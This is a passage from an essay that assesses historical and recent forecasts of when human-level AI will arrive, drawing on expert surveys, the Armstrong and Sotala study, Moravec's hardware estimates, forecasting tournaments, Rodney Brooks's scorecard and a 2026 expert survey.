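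AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares this survey with ten others from 2005 onwards. The survey's median of about 50 years was the third longest of the eleven, though respondents apparently had no options between 20 and 50 years. By contrast, all six pre-1980 public statements in a later collection put AI less than 30 years away. People with exciting forecasts are more likely to announce them, and in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, public statements give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people.

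During much of the slow period, hardly anyone published a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. Hype about human-level AI had faded after 1973, and the boom of the 1980s was mostly about narrow products. The collection Muehlhauser used contains only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Experts in 1985 mostly gave no date, so it is inaccurate to say that "AI has always been twenty years away."

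### Armstrong and Sotala's study

The best-known evidence for the twenty-year pattern comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

Of 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than amateurs and that new predictions probably shared the faults of the failed ones. They also tested the popular idea that people expect AI just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

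Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with amateurs rested on a mistake. According to *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016), they apparently misread a spreadsheet column as showing whether someone was an expert, when it recorded how that person had arrived at a prediction. Good, Moravec and Ray Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was an error, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by occupation.

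| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The twenty-year habit was therefore common among people working directly on AGI, but only about a quarter of other AI researchers' predictions fit it.

AI Impacts points out a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Failed predictions will always include too many short ones, so their resemblance to the whole collection can't show that recent forecasts are equally bad. Suppose that in 1990 five people expect AI in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years. By 2012 only the two shortest forecasts have failed, even though the group's views were evenly spread.

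The collection is also small and unrepresentative. AI Impacts cut it from 95 entries to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and predictions about other things. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the remaining entries came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018.

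One of Armstrong and Sotala's findings still holds despite all this. Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI were often fifty years apart, so many of those dates must be badly wrong, no matter when it arrives.

### Forecasts based on computing power

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) concludes from case studies that models do better than expert judgement alone. Moravec's model used his estimates of the brain's computing power and the falling price of computers to predict when people could afford a fast enough machine. Moravec recalled in 2004 how his forecasts had changed.

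| Forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | supercomputer | about 2000 |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 trillion | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot* (late 1990s) | 100 trillion | $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

The first two dates assumed spending on the scale of the Apollo programme or the weapons laboratories, which AI did not receive in those decades. *Timeline of AI timelines* gives 2010 as the date in *Mind Children*. That date probably refers to a supercomputer, which would reach the necessary speed years before a $10,000 machine.

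Moravec's later dates have held up well as hardware forecasts. In 2004 a machine that Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million passed 10 trillion operations per second. A graphics card that sold for about $1,600 in 2022 could do roughly 80 trillion simple calculations per second, so a $1,000 computer that does 100 trillion by 2030 is plausible. But the 2004 machine had the speed Moravec had once thought sufficient for human-level AI, and nobody knew how to make it intelligent. His dates are therefore more useful as estimates of when hardware would stop being the obstacle.

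Ray Kurzweil also relied on trends in computing. Armstrong and Sotala quote his prediction that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029." In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected machines to fool judges about 30 percent of the time by 2000, which was too optimistic. Kurzweil's date is still three years off, but it no longer looks far-fetched, since language models already hold typed conversations that many people can't distinguish from human ones. A long test with expert judges would be harder, and even passing it would not prove that a machine could do virtually any mental task.

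### Milestones that researchers dated

Grace asked 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, then repeated the survey in 2022 with a mostly new group. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared their answers with events up to 2023. The table shows the median year by which researchers gave each milestone a 50 percent chance of being reached. The result in the last row comes from the mathematical proofs of 2026.

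| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds, a video game | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
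| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |

By Alexander's count, the 2016 group's dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. The direction of the errors varied by field. According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, language and programming advanced faster than researchers had expected, while robotics and game playing advanced more slowly.

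Alexander finds that nine milestones came sooner than the 2022 group expected and none came later. This count is unfair to the researchers because the earliest date they gave for any milestone was 2024, so by 2023 none could have come later than forecast. There is stronger evidence against their forecasts. ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey, although the researchers had expected them to take years, and in one case ten. At least three other milestones had already been reached when they answered.

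Some researchers may have picked a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. Forecasts made this way can be accurate in one survey and badly wrong in the next. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if researchers had predicted the same wait both times, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates.

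Answers about human-level AI were even less stable. In 2016 the median researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When Grace instead asked when machines could do this in every occupation, the median was 2138. Correcting these forecasts by a few decades can't make them reliable when rewording the question moves the median by 77 years.

### Forecasting tournaments

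In forecasting tournaments, people answer narrower questions and the organizers score their answers. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a tournament in which skilled forecasters predicted the best scores AI would get on two tests a year later. One test, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. The other, MATH, has problems from high school competitions.

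| Test | Best score before the forecast | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | 13% | 50% |

Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress on MATH. When he forecast results on both tests again in 2022, they fell well within his expected range. He had learned from his mistake on one kind of question, and it is easier to learn this way when forecasters can check their predictions within a year.

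A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first results. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across this and three AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

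The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They were not pessimistic about all technology, so any correction to their AI forecasts has to be based on their record on AI. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the current trend, though many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

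Forecasters have also been too optimistic about some measures related to AI. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a forecasting website. Participants underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They had no clear bias overall, but averaging all the questions hides a large error about abilities. Prieto warns that the computing questions were partly about supercomputers that run scientific simulations, so they are weak evidence about AI.

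### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and space travel in January 2018 and has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that he was "a little too optimistic" overall, though many readers had found him very pessimistic.

Brooks mostly predicted that something would happen no earlier than a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. The scorecard is therefore a good test of whether he was too pessimistic, but it reveals little about whether he could name the right year.

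Brooks's clearest miss was his prediction that driverless taxis would not pick up and drop off passengers wherever they choose in part of a major city before 2032. By the end of 2024, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this. Brooks does not fully concede the point, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he counts Waymo's service as driverless when he marks another prediction, that such taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028. By that standard, his 2032 date was about eight years too late.

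His predictions about research were more accurate. He predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already published. Large language models fit that description, though he admits he didn't know it would be them. He marks himself as too optimistic for expecting conversational programs that remember long-term context to be in use by 2025. That is strict, since some chatbots now keep notes from one conversation to the next.

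His caution about robots has mostly proved justified. In mid-2026 he still knew of no laboratory robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He also keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true. These executives were forecasting products they hoped to sell, so their record is a reason to distrust company promises about machines in the physical world, but much weaker evidence about independent forecasts of AI in office work.

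### The forecasts of June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 and published the results in June. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system is measured against people's performance in 2025, and running it may cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

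Participants forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80 percent that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25 percent chance that it would happen by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065.

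The assumption makes the forecast dates look earlier than they are. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80 percent gives about a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Their overall median is therefore probably in the late 2050s, although group medians don't combine exactly.

These dates don't fit the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away either. According to AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions*, surveys in the mid-2010s generally pointed to between 2040 and 2050. The definitions differ, but the predicted date has stayed about the same, so the wait has shortened.

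Some individual forecasters have moved much further. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that the median date given by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) finds that forecasters mostly moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in the first months of 2026. None of these dates has arrived yet, so nobody can say whether giving less weight to the slow decades has made forecasts of human-level AI more accurate.

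To correct the June medians, we should look at the errors similar people made on similar questions. The superforecasters' misses in 2022 are the closest match, and they suggest that the panel's dates are too late for tasks with clear right answers. One of the panel's short-term forecasts may also turn out too low. Experts and superforecasters expected AI to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours, with 80 percent reliability, by the end of 2026. By 8 May, before the survey closed, one model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

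The panel's definition of AGI covers much more than such tasks, including management, negotiation and other work that is hard to mark. No tournament has yet resolved enough questions about this work to show whether forecasters expect progress too early or too late. The institute also found no consistent link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so we can't simply adopt the dates given by the most accurate short-term forecasters. A modest shift towards earlier dates seems reasonable despite Simon's mistake about chess. He was one optimistic founder forecasting a field that had barely begun, and even in 1972 the largest group of his fellow computer scientists expected a much longer wait.
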